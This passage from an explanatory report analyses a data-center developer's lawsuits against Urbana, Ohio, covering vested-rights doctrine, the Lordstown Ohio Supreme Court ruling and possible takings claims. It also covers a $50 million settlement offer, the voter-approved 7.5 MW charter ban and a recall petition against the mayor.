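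Thor wants to keep its ability to build, which would require a court order preventing the city from applying the new rules to its project. It may also want damages. WYSO obtained the complaint and quotes a passage in which Thor blames the city for "lost investment, delayed project timelines, impaired business relationships" and the community's loss of jobs and tax revenue. Plaintiffs usually introduce a claim for damages this way, but neither news report gives an amount.

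The city declined to comment. WYSO reported that the city had 21 days from the filing date to respond, which would have been July 10. The actual deadline was probably later, because the federal rules count the 21 days from formal service of the complaint and allow more time if the defendant waives service. The industry directory Baxtel lists no ruling in either case in its history of the site, which continues through the November vote, but it could easily have omitted a procedural ruling.

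### The vested-rights argument

Thor's main argument is that it has a vested right to be judged by the zoning in force when it applied. The argument has four steps:

1. In April 2025 the council made data centers a permitted use in the M-1 district.
2. Thor bought land and spent more than $19.6 million on the project, relying on that decision.
3. On February 13, 2026, while the use was still permitted, Thor submitted its site plan.
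4. The council adopted the moratorium on March 3 and repealed the zoning on June 16.

Thor argues that the city cannot use either later measure against the company's February application. WYSO reports that the complaint cites case law to support this, but WYSO does not name the decisions.

The obvious candidate for a precedent is *Gibson v. Oberlin* (1960), an Ohio Supreme Court case about a building permit for an apartment complex. According to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026), the court held that a property owner gains the right to a permit by applying for it. Without such a rule, a city could delay a valid application until it had rewritten its zoning.

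*Gibson* makes the second step of Thor's argument largely unnecessary. If filing a proper application secures the right, it does not matter whether the applicant has spent $20,000 or $20 million, and no amount of spending can make an improper application proper. The spending matters more to the argument that the city unfairly encouraged an investment and then made it useless. Ohio courts rarely accept that argument against a government exercising its regulatory powers, but the spending could count for more under the federal Constitution.

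Thor has some good evidence of reliance. All its known land purchases came after the April 2025 vote, and the city itself wrote in a public notice that the developer had bought land "in reliance on" the new ordinances.

Thor's three land purchases account for about $8.5 million of the $19.6 million, and neither news account of the complaint itemizes the remaining $11.1 million or so. Engineering, legal work and payments to reserve electrical service or equipment could explain much of it. But that is a lot to have spent beyond land on a project whose engineer reportedly said in February that the application was not ready.

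Some of the spending also came too late to support the argument. Thor paid about $3.4 million of the land cost on June 5, three months after the moratorium. If the $19.6 million includes that purchase, as Thor's reference to assembling 230 acres suggests, at most $16.2 million was spent before the moratorium. But if an earlier contract bound Thor to buy the land, the date of the contract would matter more than the date of the sale.

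Thor's accounts of its early dealings with Urbana appear to conflict. In the lawsuit, Thor says it worked with city officials for more than a year, during which the annexation and zoning changes took place. But in March the companies told the council they began evaluating the land in mid-2025, after those changes. Both could be true if Thor is counting work by Highland, the original developer, as its own. The city's lawyers would still want to know who was talking to officials in April 2025 and what they said.

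### The incomplete application

Urbana can accept most of this history and still dispute the third step. Its best argument is that Thor never filed an application that could secure a right. The appeals board had already found the application incomplete, and Peak of Ohio reported that, according to the city, Thor's own engineers at Choice One had said it wasn't ready.

The reply is strong because developers could otherwise easily abuse the filing rule. A developer who heard that a council was considering a moratorium could submit a few drawings, keep the old zoning indefinitely and design the project later. The reported remark by Choice One makes Thor's filing look close to that. But a developer may legally hurry to beat a rule change, and Thor would have a good case if its application had contained everything the code required.

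Thor can argue that staff were wrong about what the code required, or that the missing items were minor and staff should have asked for them instead of refusing to process the application. It can also point out that staff were unsure whether the project needed a site plan or a major subdivision, which made it harder to know what a complete application would contain. The strength of these arguments depends on what was missing.

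Thor could also argue that correcting the application became pointless once the moratorium took effect. That would explain why it did not try after March 3, but not why it apparently submitted nothing more in the previous 18 days. The Ohio Supreme Court has since shown little sympathy for a developer that had not finished applying when a village stopped the process.

Urbana may have a second reply, which would apply even if Thor's site plan was complete. The owner in *Gibson* had applied for a building permit, and a site plan is often an earlier step. Urbana's code requires a permit from the Zoning Inspector before construction. If the code treats that permit as a separate, later application, the site plan might not have secured Thor's right. The Lordstown decision makes this argument more promising than it was when Thor sued.

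### The Lordstown ruling

Bristolville 25 Developer wanted to build four three-story data centers on industrially zoned land in Lordstown, a village in Trumbull County in northeastern Ohio. Business Journal Daily puts the cost at $3.6 billion and reports that the company submitted its proposal on October 20, 2025. The next day, the village's zoning administrator told the company that a ban on data centers was pending. The ban had already received its second reading, according to Marietta Times' *Village with data center moratorium won’t have to consider site plan* (2026).

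The village council adopted the ban 6–0 on November 3. Bristolville and a property owner, BHGH Properties, then asked the Ohio Supreme Court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials perform a legal duty. They wanted the village to accept, review and act on the submission.

Lordstown's first defense was much like Urbana's. WFMJ's *Lordstown* reports that the village denied refusing to review the plan and said the application was incomplete. In its formal answer, covered in WFMJ's *Lordstown answers data center developer’s legal action in Ohio Supreme Court*, the village told the court that it had repealed the ban. It also admitted that illness had closed its zoning office on the day Bristolville filed and the day after. In place of the ban, the village adopted a six-month moratorium in January 2026 and later extended it through the end of the year.

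The court ruled unanimously for the village on October 20, 2026, exactly a year after Bristolville filed. According to Court News Ohio's summary of the unsigned opinion, the moratorium suspended the village's duty to review site plans, so Bristolville could win only if the moratorium was unenforceable against its submission. Bristolville relied on *Gibson* to argue that the moratorium was unenforceable.

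The court said Bristolville had misapplied *Gibson*. Lordstown has a four-step review in which village officials and their engineer examine the plans, ask for more detail and then send a final version to the planning and zoning commission. A developer can apply for a zoning permit only after the commission approves the site plan. Bristolville had delivered a draft at the start of this process. The court said the village might have had a duty to act if Bristolville had completed every step required to apply for a permit. Because it had not, the village did not have to consider the proposal.

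Bristolville also cited *Fairmount Center v. Arnold* (1941). In that case, a property owner's permit for a commercial building expired before construction, and the city council then passed an emergency ordinance that would have prohibited the building. The 1941 court ordered the city to grant a new permit because the city had not followed its own process for changing the zoning and the owner would otherwise have qualified. The court hearing Bristolville's case found that this decision did not help Bristolville either.

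*Fairmount Center* might help Thor more. Urbana adopted its moratorium as an emergency measure, and Thor claims the city violated its own charter and zoning code. If the charter required readings or a hearing that the council skipped, a judge could set the moratorium aside. The argument would be much weaker against the June repeal, which went through the Planning Commission, a public hearing and three readings. Thor would also have to show that it qualified for approval under the old rules, and its application was incomplete.

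The two disputes compare as follows:

| Point | Lordstown | Urbana |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning at the time of filing | Industrial land where data centers were allowed | M-1 land where data centers were a permitted use |
| Warning of a change | A ban had received its second reading | The council had discussed a moratorium ten days earlier |
| What the developer filed | A draft site plan, at the start of a four-step review | A site plan application that staff called incomplete |
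| First restriction | A ban, 14 days after filing | A moratorium, 18 days after filing |
| Official response | The village began a review, then suspended it | Staff refused to process the application, apparently before the moratorium |
| Later restriction | A moratorium through the end of 2026 | A permanent repeal of the zoning |
| Legal route | A mandamus petition to the Ohio Supreme Court | A county appeal and a federal lawsuit |

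Most of these facts help Urbana. Both developers filed when data centers were allowed but officials were already considering restrictions, and neither had applied for a permit to build. Urbana's appeals board also formally ruled that Thor's application was incomplete. Thor's position may be weaker than Bristolville's in one respect, since Lordstown sent Bristolville's draft to the village engineer for review, while Urbana's staff would not process Thor's application.

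That refusal also gives Thor its best way to distinguish its case from Lordstown's. The Ohio Supreme Court excused Lordstown from reviewing a plan while a moratorium was in force, but Urbana apparently turned Thor away during the 18 days when it had no moratorium. If staff had a duty to process the application then, the later moratorium does not excuse the refusal. Thor would still have to show that the application was good enough to create that duty.

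Urbana also differs from Lordstown because its council specifically added data centers to the permitted uses in 2025, and Thor says it invested because of that. This makes Urbana's reversal look more unfair. However, *Gibson* protects applicants because they applied under the old rules, whatever the council's reasons for adopting them, so the unfairness probably matters more to the federal claims.

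Lordstown's mayor, Jackie Woodward, called the decision a victory for all Ohio municipalities and said it "allows each community to decide what they want," according to The Vindicator's *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center* (2026). The ruling is important in Ohio, which has more than 100 data center moratoriums, according to the Marietta Times. But Woodward overstated its effect, because the court left *Gibson* in place. A developer that finishes every required step before a moratorium begins could still have a right to a decision under the old zoning.

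Other developers are testing the rule at different stages of the process. K-Nova II asked the Ohio Supreme Court to make the village of Commercial Point process and vote on a major site plan despite an 18-month moratorium (Scioto Post, *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*). Prologis had gone much further in Trenton before the rules changed. It filed a federal suit arguing that the city's new ban is unconstitutional and cannot apply to its already permitted project (Nissley, 2026, *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*). Lawyers for Trenton taxpayers disagree. Construction was continuing when the suit became public (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*). A win for Prologis would therefore do little for Thor, which has no permit and no building under construction.

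### What the state court could not decide

A federal judge must follow the Ohio Supreme Court's interpretation of Ohio law when deciding Thor's claims under the zoning code and other state rules. The judge could also decline to hear those claims and leave them to the state courts. But the Lordstown ruling cannot determine whether Urbana violated the US Constitution, so its effect on the case depends on which constitutional claims Thor has made.

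A due process claim usually requires a property interest that the government took away without fair procedures or for no rational reason. If Thor's claim is about losing the approval, owning the land is not enough. Thor would have to show that it was entitled to the approval, and federal courts look largely to state law to decide that. The M-1 rules help Thor because officials have little discretion to refuse a permitted use that meets the code. But Lordstown helps the city, since a developer that has not completed the application process will struggle to show that it was entitled to approval.

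Thor has also challenged the appeal process, probably on the grounds its lawyer raised at the board hearing. Even if a judge agreed, the remedy would likely be another hearing, which would help Thor little unless the board changed its mind about the application.

A takings claim would depend less on Lordstown. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a rule can sometimes restrict the use of land so much that it counts as a taking. Thor would not need a vested right to build a data center, because it owns the land. A court would usually consider how much value the land lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of government action caused the loss.

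Thor's expectations were reasonable in autumn 2025, when the zoning permitted its plan, but much less so on June 5, 2026. The land remains in a manufacturing district beside a working factory, so it still has valuable uses. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month building moratorium was not automatically a taking. Urbana's moratorium lasts 12 months and covers one use. The permanent repeal gives Thor a better argument than the moratorium does, but the company would still need to prove a severe loss.

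Courts normally base compensation for a taking on the property's loss in value, so Thor could not just claim its legal and engineering expenses, and the award would not necessarily equal the $19.6 million. But land where a hyperscale data center is allowed could be worth far more than Thor paid, and experts for the two sides could estimate its value very differently.

That uncertainty can lead a local government to compromise before any court rules. In Hill County, Texas, a federal lawsuit challenged a data center moratorium and sought $100 million on a takings-based claim, as K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) reported on June 8. Two days later, the firm's *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) reported that the county had replaced the pause with new approval procedures. Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, adopted a one-year moratorium in June and then exempted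 a proposed data center. Y94's *Inver Grove Heights City Council approves moratorium carve-out for proposed data center* (2026) attributes the exemption to a lawsuit and a threat of tens of millions of dollars in damages.

Neither retreat shows that the developer would have won. Even a weak damages claim can frighten a city, especially one of Urbana's size. An award of $19.6 million would be more than twice Urbana's projected 2026 budget of $8.8 million. The city nevertheless kept its restrictions and later asked voters for a permanent ban.

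### The $50 million offer

When Thor sued, it said it looked forward to "resolving this matter fairly" and remaining a partner to Urbana. It later offered a $50 million settlement that would cap the campus at 2 million square feet, according to the directory Baxtel. Baxtel does not give the date of the offer, a payment schedule or the council's response. It also does not specify who would pay, but presumably Thor would pay the city, since Baxtel presents the cap as a concession by Thor too.

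If Thor offered Urbana $50 million as a single payment on top of ordinary taxes, the offer was large for the city. It equals nearly six years of the city's budget, or about $4,500 for each resident. Thor had projected that the project would bring the city $3 million a year, so $50 million would match almost 17 years of that revenue. If the property were valued and its taxes divided as in Trenton, the city would receive roughly $1 million a year, and the offer would match about 50 years of revenue. The offer would be worth much less if Thor meant to spread the money over decades or count taxes it would owe anyway.

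The floor-area cap was less generous, at about 4.3 times the size of the building that Thor first described to residents. A limit that high would mainly allow Thor to expand the project. Floor area is also a poor way to limit the effects that worried residents, because a tenant can install more powerful servers without enlarging the building. A cap on megawatts would have limited electricity demand and, indirectly, the number of cooling fans and backup generators.

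The settlement would also have given Thor more than it could expect from winning on vested rights. A vested right would protect the project in the February application, which was apparently one building, and Thor did not yet own about 100 of the 230 acres, whereas the settlement would have secured a campus. That may explain why Thor, which says it had spent $19.6 million, offered more than two and a half times that amount to end the dispute. Thor may also have doubted that its application would hold up in court.

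Saline Township, Michigan, accepted a more detailed settlement in October 2025. Planet Detroit (2025) reports that a consent judgment, a settlement a court can enforce, allowed a data center to proceed in the community of 2,277 people. It included $8 million for area fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community investment fund. The payments total $14 million, or about $6,100 per resident, compared with $4,500 per resident in Urbana.

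The other terms of the Michigan deal address several concerns that Urbana's residents raised. The judgment limits noise to 55 decibels and bans the use of water for cooling at the site. It also protects about 200 acres of wetlands, open space and farmland, and requires a fund to pay for decommissioning the facility. Thor could have made its promises about noise, water and electric bills enforceable in the same way. Baxtel's one-sentence description of the settlement offer includes no such terms, but it may be incomplete.

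Urbana's council evidently did not accept the settlement offer. If Thor made it before August, when the council had approved a ballot measure for a permanent ban, that measure was effectively a refusal. If Thor made it later, the council would have been considering a settlement while asking voters to rule out the project. Since November 3, the council has probably been unable to accept the offer on its own, because a campus of that size would almost certainly exceed the 7.5 MW limit in the voters' ban. Thor would need a court to set the ban aside or voters to change it.

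## The charter ban and the effort to recall the mayor

Before the council began repealing the zoning, residents looked for ways to stop the data center themselves. They met at the Champaign County Fairgrounds on a Tuesday evening in April 2026, probably April 7, in place of a canceled council meeting. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana residents hold public meeting to discuss proposed data center project* reports that they discussed a statewide ban, a repeal of the zoning, local initiative petitions, legal action, and recall petitions against the mayor and council members.

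The meeting ended without any official decisions, but the council started the repeal two weeks later, and residents later tried several of the other options. On July 7, resident Nicole Nawman began a petition to amend the city charter to ban large data centers, and another resident, James Cropper, began one to recall Mayor Bill Bean. Voters approved a ban in November, but no result had been reported for the recall by early December.

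### The statewide petition

The statewide proposal would amend the Ohio Constitution to ban data centers that need more than 25 MW. Its sponsor, a volunteer group called Conserve Ohio, cleared the first legal steps quickly. The attorney general certified the petition's title and summary on March 26, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Title and Summary Certified* (2026). A week later, the state Ballot Board voted unanimously to keep the proposal as a single measure. Splitting it would have at least doubled the signatures required, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026).

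That left about three months to collect enough valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* gives the required number as 413,487. The campaign missed the July 1 deadline. Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* reports that it collected 76,626 signatures and that organizers now aim for the fall of 2027.

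Conserve Ohio says it is confident its proposal will make the 2027 ballot, but it will need to collect signatures faster. It gathered roughly 25,000 a month in the spring. Another year at that rate would bring the total to about 375,000, and election officials usually reject some signatures. The November results elsewhere in Ohio may help it recruit more volunteers.

Nawman was the group's lead organizer in Champaign County and lives half a mile from Thor's site. She began the Urbana petition six days after the statewide deadline passed. In WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute*, she says the statewide campaign made her realize that residents could also try for a local ban.

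### Why a repeal was not enough

A later council could reverse the June repeal because it was an ordinance. Nawman's amendment is to the charter, the city's basic law, and WYSO reports that only another ballot issue could reverse it.

Residents had good reason to want that protection. The council had voted unanimously to allow data centers in April 2025 and unanimously to stop allowing them 14 months later, so it might reverse itself again. Thor had also just sued, and restoring the zoning would have been an obvious way to settle. Thor later offered $50 million, which would have tempted any council with an $8.8 million budget.

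The drawback is that the city council can no longer allow a large data center in exchange for enforceable limits on noise and water, as Saline Township did in Michigan. Fixing even a drafting mistake in the amendment would also require an election.

A charter ban is still not permanent. Under the Ohio Constitution, two-thirds of a city council can propose a charter amendment, which in Urbana means five of the seven members. Supporters of a data center could also use the same petition process as Nawman. A reversal would be fairly easy to get onto the ballot but harder to pass.

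### From petition to ballot

Nawman needed signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the most recent municipal election. Even if 4,000 people had voted, a high turnout for a city of 11,000, the requirement would have been only 400 signatures. The early online petitions had thousands of names, but anyone anywhere could sign them, whereas a charter petition counts only city voters and the county Board of Elections checks each signature.

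She told WYSO that the campaign had "well surpassed" the minimum but gave no number. She turned in the petition on a Tuesday in July, at most three weeks after she started.

The early filing mattered because a city council must also vote to put a petitioned amendment on the ballot. In Johnstown, another Ohio city, organizers filed 180 signatures on September 2, two days before the deadline for the November ballot. The board validated 133 of them, but the council could not gather enough members for a special meeting in time, according to The Reporting Project's *Petition to ban large scale data centers in Johnstown has enough signatures*.

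Opposition from a city council can cause more trouble for a petition than a late filing. Residents of Trenton, Ohio, submitted a petition for a data center ban with 336 valid signatures, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. They believed they needed 128, or 10% of the people who had voted in November 2025. The council refused to certify the petition because it believed the rule required 10% of all registered voters, or 820 signatures. The Ohio Supreme Court unanimously sided with the residents, according to WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026).

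There is no report of a similar fight in Urbana. The Marietta Times reported in August that the council had approved a ballot measure for a permanent ban. The measure was probably Nawman's amendment, since a valid petition needs a council vote to reach the ballot, but the council could have proposed its own version.

### The vote and the 7.5 MW limit

Urbana voters approved the ban on November 3 (Martinez-Smiley, 2026, *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*). Baxtel lists the threshold as 7.5 MW but does not give the vote totals. The margin was probably wide, judging by similar votes in the region, such as Trenton's, where a ban passed 80–20 (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*).

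Baxtel is an imperfect source for the threshold, since it dates the zoning board's rejection of Thor's site plan to February, before Thor had appealed to the board. But an error in the threshold would make little difference to Thor, because its first building would probably need between 100 and 200 MW, far more than either 7.5 or 25 MW.

The difference matters more for smaller projects. The table converts each limit into floor area, using the power per square foot of the data center Prologis is building in Trenton.

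| Place | Limit | Rule above the limit | Approximate floor area at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urbana | 7.5 MW | Ban | 26,000 square feet |
| Grove City, Ohio | 20 MW | Voters must approve the project | 70,000 square feet |
| Trenton | 25 MW | Ban | 88,000 square feet |
| All of Ohio (proposed for 2027) | 25 MW | Ban | 88,000 square feet |

Thor could not meet Urbana's limit by installing more efficient servers. A 460,000-square-foot building that used only 7.5 MW would have about one-seventeenth as much power per square foot as the Trenton project, so most of it would have to stand empty or be used for something else.

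According to the Tribune Chronicle, Conserve Ohio defends 25 MW as the line between a manageable facility and an industrial one that can use as much power as a small town. By that reasoning, Urbana had grounds for a lower threshold. All the homes in the city probably use about 5 MW on average, so a 25 MW data center could use five times as much, and even one running at 7.5 MW would use more than the homes do.

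News reports often describe the statewide limit as 25 megawatts "a month", which is confusing because a megawatt measures the rate of electricity use. The figure probably refers to the highest demand a utility records each month. Ballotpedia describes the limit as an "aggregate power demand", which suggests that a developer would have to add up the demand of all the equipment at a site.

The same detail could matter in Urbana. If the charter applies the limit to each building, a developer could propose several buildings just under 7.5 MW each. Thor would need about 20 of them to reach 150 MW. That approach would fail if the charter counts the whole campus.

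The charter ban also does not make small data centers legal. The June repeal removed data centers of every size from the M-1 district, and the moratorium bars those over 10,000 square feet until March 2027. The charter ban is more lenient than either measure but harder to undo. If a later council restores data centers to the zoning code, it can allow only those within the charter's 7.5 MW limit.

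### Other votes on November 3

Voters across the country also favored limits on data centers that day, in 40 of 41 local measures, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Ohio passed three full bans and eight partial ones. Urbana's is presumably among the partial bans, because it exempts smaller facilities. The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio* reports that all 18 Ohio communities with a measure on the ballot chose to restrict data centers. Piqua, west of Urbana, passed its ban by 2 to 1, and roughly 80% of voters in Wilmington rejected rezoning four parcels for data centers. These results are strong evidence about places that already had a dispute, but weaker evidence about places where nobody had organized a petition.

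### What the ban means for Thor

Nawman told WYSO that she was not sure how a charter amendment would affect Thor's proposal. The effect depends largely on the lawsuits.

If Thor loses, the ban rules out most of the ways it could try again. Before November, it could have hoped to file a new application after persuading a later council to restore the zoning, or after a court struck down the repeal. Now, even if one of those things happened, a new application for a building of that size would violate the charter.

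If Thor wins on vested rights, the ban probably will not stop the project it applied for in February, because the vote came even later than the repeal. The ban would still apply to any larger campus.

The vote also does not protect the city from Thor's federal claims. In *Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), a case about another Ohio city, the US Supreme Court allowed a charter rule that sent zoning changes to the voters, but said a landowner could still challenge an arbitrary result in court. The ban might help Thor argue that the city took its property, because the loss of the data center use now looks more permanent. It probably helps only a little, since the June repeal had already removed that use.

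Trenton shows how uncertain a ban's effect on an existing project can be. In July an organizer there said the amendment would not stop the data center already under construction, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). On election night, *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reported that the result put that building's future in question and blocked the annexation of 600 acres for an Amazon project. Thor's position is closer to Amazon's in that Thor has no building under construction.

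A ban can also end a project without any ruling. After Defiance, Upper Sandusky and the city of Oregon, Ohio, passed charter limits, local officials said a developer had already abandoned a significant proposal, according to WBNOWQCT's *Voters approve charter amendments last week that restrict data centers* (2026). Thor has more reason to stay because it has bought 230 acres and filed two cases. As of early December, there were no reports that it had withdrawn.

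The charter applies only inside the city limits, so it could not stop a data center in the surrounding townships, even one that drew on the same groundwater as Cedar Bog. The statewide amendment would cover that land, but only for data centers above 25 MW.

### The recall petition

Cropper's petition needed signatures equal to 15% of the votes cast in the last municipal election. If he collected enough and officials certified them, Bean would have five days to resign before the city had to hold a recall election.

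The main complaint was that the city had not been open about the data center. Cropper told WYSO that residents felt lied to and betrayed, and that officials had worked with Thor on tax breaks for a year and a half. He admitted that residents had become "complacent" and had stayed away from council meetings because they thought the city was doing well.

The complaint about openness can reasonably be directed at Bean. He told residents early in 2026 that nobody had discussed definitive plans for a data center, and Thor submitted a site plan within weeks. The claim about tax breaks is weaker, because the city almost certainly had no tax agreement with Thor. The council also passed the 2025 zoning 7–0, so removing the mayor would not remove the people who voted for it.

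Cropper also argued that Bean's administration had caused lawsuits against the city, citing Thor's county appeal, which WYSO dates to May, and the federal suit in June. But Thor sued mainly because the city had refused its application and adopted the moratorium, and opponents of the data center had wanted the city to block it. The better criticism is that the city invited the investment in 2025 without first finding out whether residents would accept it.

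The city's law director resigned shortly before WYSO's report in July. Mark Feinstein, who drafted the moratorium, had held the post that spring. WYSO gives no reason for the resignation, which may have been unrelated to the dispute, but it came at a bad time because the city had two lawsuits to defend. Cropper doubted that many attorneys would want to "jump into this mess" and said the city was in limbo.

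WYSO could not reach Bean for comment, and several council members declined to comment or did not respond by its deadline. The closest thing to a reply was a statement Bean issued before the petition began, about his administration's work over the past 15 years. Peak of Ohio reported that he issued it at the end of a council meeting in May, after residents had again complained about transparency.

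When Nawman filed her petition, Cropper said he had more than half the signatures he needed for the recall. Half of the required 15% is 7.5%, so he may have had about three-quarters as many signatures as the charter petition required. The ban still seems to have been more popular than the recall, because Nawman comfortably passed her minimum in the same few weeks. A resident could easily oppose data centers without wanting to remove a mayor who had been in office since 2011.

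As of early December 2026, there was no report that the recall had qualified for a ballot or that Bean had resigned. On November 3, voters in Piqua recalled three city commissioners and banned data centers, according to *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026). Those commissioners, who included the mayor and vice mayor, had approved a data center for Meta a year earlier. Urbana's government, by contrast, had blocked Thor's project by the time Cropper began collecting signatures, which probably made a recall seem less urgent.
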